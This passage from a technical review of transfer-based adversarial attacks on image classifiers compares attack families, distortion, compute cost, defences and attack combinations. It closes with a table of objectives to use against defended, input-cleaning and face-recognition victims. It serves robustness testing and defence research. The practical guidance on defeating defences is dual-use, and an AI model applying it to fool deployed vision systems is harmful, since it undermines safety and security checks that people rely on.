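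Wang and colleagues tested each attack on four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Their averages include ResNet-50, which raises most scores because it is usually the surrogate. The averages below cover only the other 12 models and defences. The table shows the best untargeted attack in each of five families, with momentum alone for comparison.

| What the family changes | Best attack | Average success |
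|---|---|---|
| The input | OPS | 90.4% |
| The surrogate | DRA | 85.8% |
| The gradient calculation | MEF | 75.7% |
| A trained generator replaces the iterative attack | LTP | 73.0% |
| The objective function | BFA | 68.9% |
| Momentum alone | – | 33.1% |

OPS combines random perturbations with transformations of the input. DRA is the surrogate that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to follow the density of each class, and BFA is the feature-driven attack. MEF looks for flat regions. If a broader definition of a loss includes that, MEF is the best loss-based attack at 75.7%, which is still well below the best attacks that change the input or the surrogate.

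These differences do not isolate the value of each idea. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, and the gradient penalty of Ge and colleagues, for example, uses 40 gradients per step in its published form. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between families can mislead, and they ask researchers to report the computing resources they use.

Some published gains nearly vanish in the benchmark. Momentum alone has a 57.9% success rate on VGG-16. Adding the penalty on interactions between pixels raises this to 59.4%, while an attack that rescales the logits with a temperature gets 57.3%. LGV averages 44.4% on the nine models and defences outside the surrogate ensemble, compared with 52.2% for a plain ensemble. However, LGV originally ran for 50 steps, so the ten used here may be too few.

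The ranking of feature losses depends on the experiment. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature importance-aware attack beat random resizing by 61.8% to 36.9% on a vision transformer. In the 2026 benchmark, resizing did better, at 27.5% to 12.6%. The earlier experiment used 50 steps instead of 10 and chose the best layer for the feature attack, but it also gave resizing five copies per step. The two studies differ in other settings too, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

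An attack that works well when any wrong label counts can fail when it must produce a particular one. BFA's success rate averaged 2.5% in the targeted tests and was only 24.8% even on the surrogate. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, had the best targeted result. It was designed for untargeted attacks but averaged 53.0%, well above the Everywhere attack and nearly five times the rate of the logit loss.

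### Visible distortion at the same budget

A budget of 16 levels limits the largest change to a pixel value, not the typical one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured how visible each attack was at this budget when the surrogate was a ResNet-50. The table shows one of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value. LPIPS compares two images using the features of a neural network, and a higher value means a more noticeable difference.

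| Attack | Typical change, in levels | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| Random resizing | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| Feature importance | 12.0 | 0.225 | 97.5% | 61.8% |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| Generator with relativistic cross-entropy | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

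Random resizing improves transfer with almost no loss of visual quality. Momentum increases the size of the typical change by nearly half, so some of its advantage may come from using more of the perturbation budget. The generator changes almost every pixel value by nearly the full 16 levels allowed. In a user study, ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of adversarial images, and the images made by generators had the lowest visual quality.

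Distortion can also reveal which attack produced an image. A classifier trained on adversarial images picked the correct method out of 24 in 60.4% of cases, and it classified every image from the generators correctly.

The study did not cover the logit loss or rescaled cross-entropy, so testers need to measure the distortion these cause. They can then compare losses at the same LPIPS as well as the same budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared its own attack at the same LPIPS with another that limits LPIPS instead of the change per pixel. Its own attack averaged 80.4% and the other 58.1%.

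### Computing, tuning and white-box costs

Changing how the loss is calculated from the class scores adds almost no computation per step, while the reverse perturbation and patch matching need thousands of gradients per image. The time needed to compute each gradient also varies. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took 2.3 minutes per image to attack through a diffusion model that cleans the image, whereas 300 steps on an ordinary classifier took about three seconds in the 2021 re-test.

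Tuning can take longer than the final test. Comparing four temperatures against the logit loss on 1,000 images, at three seconds per image, takes about four hours on one graphics card. The tester has to repeat this for each new surrogate. Choosing a layer for a feature loss may be easier, since Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the same middle layer of a network worked best for all the single-layer attacks they compared.

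Attacks designed for transfer can also be weak on the surrogate itself. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 4 levels, the plain attack had a white-box success rate of 32.2%, compared with 13.4% for OPS, 8.6% for BFA and 2.0% for Pixel2Feature. A tester who used only Pixel2Feature to measure white-box robustness would estimate the model's accuracy at 98%, compared with 68% under the plain attack.

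### Defended victims

A defended model's errors on unaltered images can be mistaken for successful transfer. In the study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, one adversarially trained classifier misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images. The plain attack succeeded 22.1% of the time, so it had no measurable effect. Feature importance reached 25.1%. The same problem probably affects the 2026 benchmark, where the plain attack succeeds 39.7% of the time on the adversarially trained model and momentum only 40.6%.

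The surrogate matters far more than the loss here. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one, the attack success rate rose to 62.0% on the same defended classifier but fell from 72.7% to 68.7% on the undefended VGG-19.

In their July 2026 study of defences, Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16 levels overstates transfer, because such a large change may damage the image for any model. They used 500 images and an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, and averaged transfer over three undefended victims (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B).

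| Attack | Untargeted, 16 levels | Untargeted, 4 levels | Targeted, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The ranking of BFA and MEF changes with the budget, although the difference between them is small at both budgets. The drop in success rates at the smaller budget shows that a result at 16 levels is a poor measure of robustness to smaller changes. It does not prove that the successes at 16 levels came from general damage to the image, because a smaller budget makes every attack harder.

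Sharing an architecture did not help when the training differed. At 4 levels, none of the seven attacks exceeded 2.2% when transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, the more elaborate OPS attack lost its advantage, averaging 5.9% against 5.8% for the plain attack.

These rates are low partly because the victims are hard to fool at all. To account for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the attack's white-box success rate on the victim. The plain attack transferred from Swin-B to ViT-B at 13.6%, and its white-box success rate on ViT-B was 42.0%, which gives a normalised rate of 0.32. From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B, the normalised rate was only 0.10. The measure requires the victim's weights, so it suits experiments on known models rather than real black-box tests.

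Defences that clean the image before classification were more vulnerable. Attacks on the classifier alone had an average success rate of 16.5% against eight such defences. The rate rose to 79.5% when the attack placed a small diffusion-based cleaner in front of the classifier and averaged the cross-entropy over five random runs of the cleaner. The surrogate and the victim used the same classifier in all these tests, so the results show that one cleaner can substitute for another, but they do not measure transfer to a system whose classifier is also unknown.

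### Training a model to resist transfer

Defenders can make transfer harder by changing ordinary training settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 8 levels. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings. A separate query attack could send each victim up to 500 altered images, adjusting them based on the victim's outputs. The table shows the victim's accuracy.

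| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Training the victim with a low learning rate makes its loss less smooth, and its gradients match those of typical surrogates less well. But it also makes the victim less accurate and less resistant to query attacks. Lower weight decay and larger batches also reduced transfer.

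Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that balanced all three measures. Their best single model scored 87% on unaltered images, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training scored 86%, 69% and 68%, but could take 40 hours on a graphics card. JPEG compression scored only 35% under transfer attacks. Dividing the training data among five networks and averaging their logits gave 87%, 62% and 44%. A tester should also attack such a defence with surrogates trained at a low learning rate, because default surrogates may overstate its robustness.

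Smoothness causes a related problem for ensembles. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) found that smoother networks are individually more robust, but that adversarial examples transfer more easily between them. Its training method, LOTOS, counters this by making corresponding layers of different networks most sensitive to different directions.

Another defence, PubDef, trains a model on adversarial images from 24 public models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested it with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, four times the limit in PubDef's original tests. The defended model classified 95.4% of their unaltered images correctly, but the plain attack misled it on 48.7% of images and the best generator misled it on 99.3%.

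### Which combinations add up

Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of attacks from different families. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did test some, and found that the ranking within a family stayed largely the same after they added a method from another family. This supports choosing the best method in each family before combining them. Experiments from the preceding sections give more specific evidence:

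| Starting attack | Addition | Change in transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Reverse perturbation with a late start | 74.9% to 88.5% |
| Temperature 5, same models | Cosine loss | 77.8% to 82.4% |
| Random resizing | Manifold anchor and learned start | 31.7% to 43.8% |
| Noise on the weights | Noise on the input | 28.0% to 45.1% |
| Global feature loss | Patch matching | 69.2% to 85.5% |
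| Penalty on input sensitivity | Penalty on weight sensitivity | 74.3% to 75.2% |
| Fixed temperature | Top-two margin | No improvement |
| Logit loss with scaled copies | Normalised logits | Slightly worse |

Most of the large gains come from additions that change a different part of the attack. Combining two ways of rescaling the same logits adds little or nothing. How well even a useful pair works may depend on the surrogate, since attacks that combined temperature and cosine almost never transferred from VGG-16.

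Testing whether the gains from two changes add up takes four runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. When the anchor and the learned start were tested this way on the plain attack, using both gained more than the sum of their separate gains. No experiment described here combines a rescaled score loss, a feature loss, a flatness penalty and a Bayesian surrogate, so adding their separate gains is not a reliable way to predict the combined result.

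### Matching the objective to the test

The following choices are starting points for a comparison on a practice victim.

| Situation | Objective to try | Reason | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier | Cross-entropy with resizing and a gradient penalty | Other score losses barely change untargeted success | The loss at the image falls without a higher average nearby |
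| Targeted attack with one surrogate | Target logit, or cross-entropy at a temperature of 10 to 20 | The push does not concentrate on one rival class | The logit margin stops growing early |
| The victim returns several labels | Relative cross-entropy | It pushes the true class further down the ranking | The average rank worsens, but the true class stays in the returned list |
| The victim has different classes or another task | Feature distance | It does not need shared labels | The distance changes, but a simple classifier on the same features keeps its label |
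| Adversarially trained victim | Cross-entropy on an adversarially trained surrogate | Robust models share some weaknesses | Success equals the error rate on unaltered images |
| The victim cleans its input | Cross-entropy averaged over runs of a similar cleaner | The perturbation has to survive cleaning | It works only against simple filters |
| Training data and computing time are available | Average loss over LGV weights | Varied, smoother surrogates transfer better | One victim accounts for most of the gain |
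| Visible patch on a face | Search within a face generator | It favours features that face models share | Pasting in an unoptimised face works as well |
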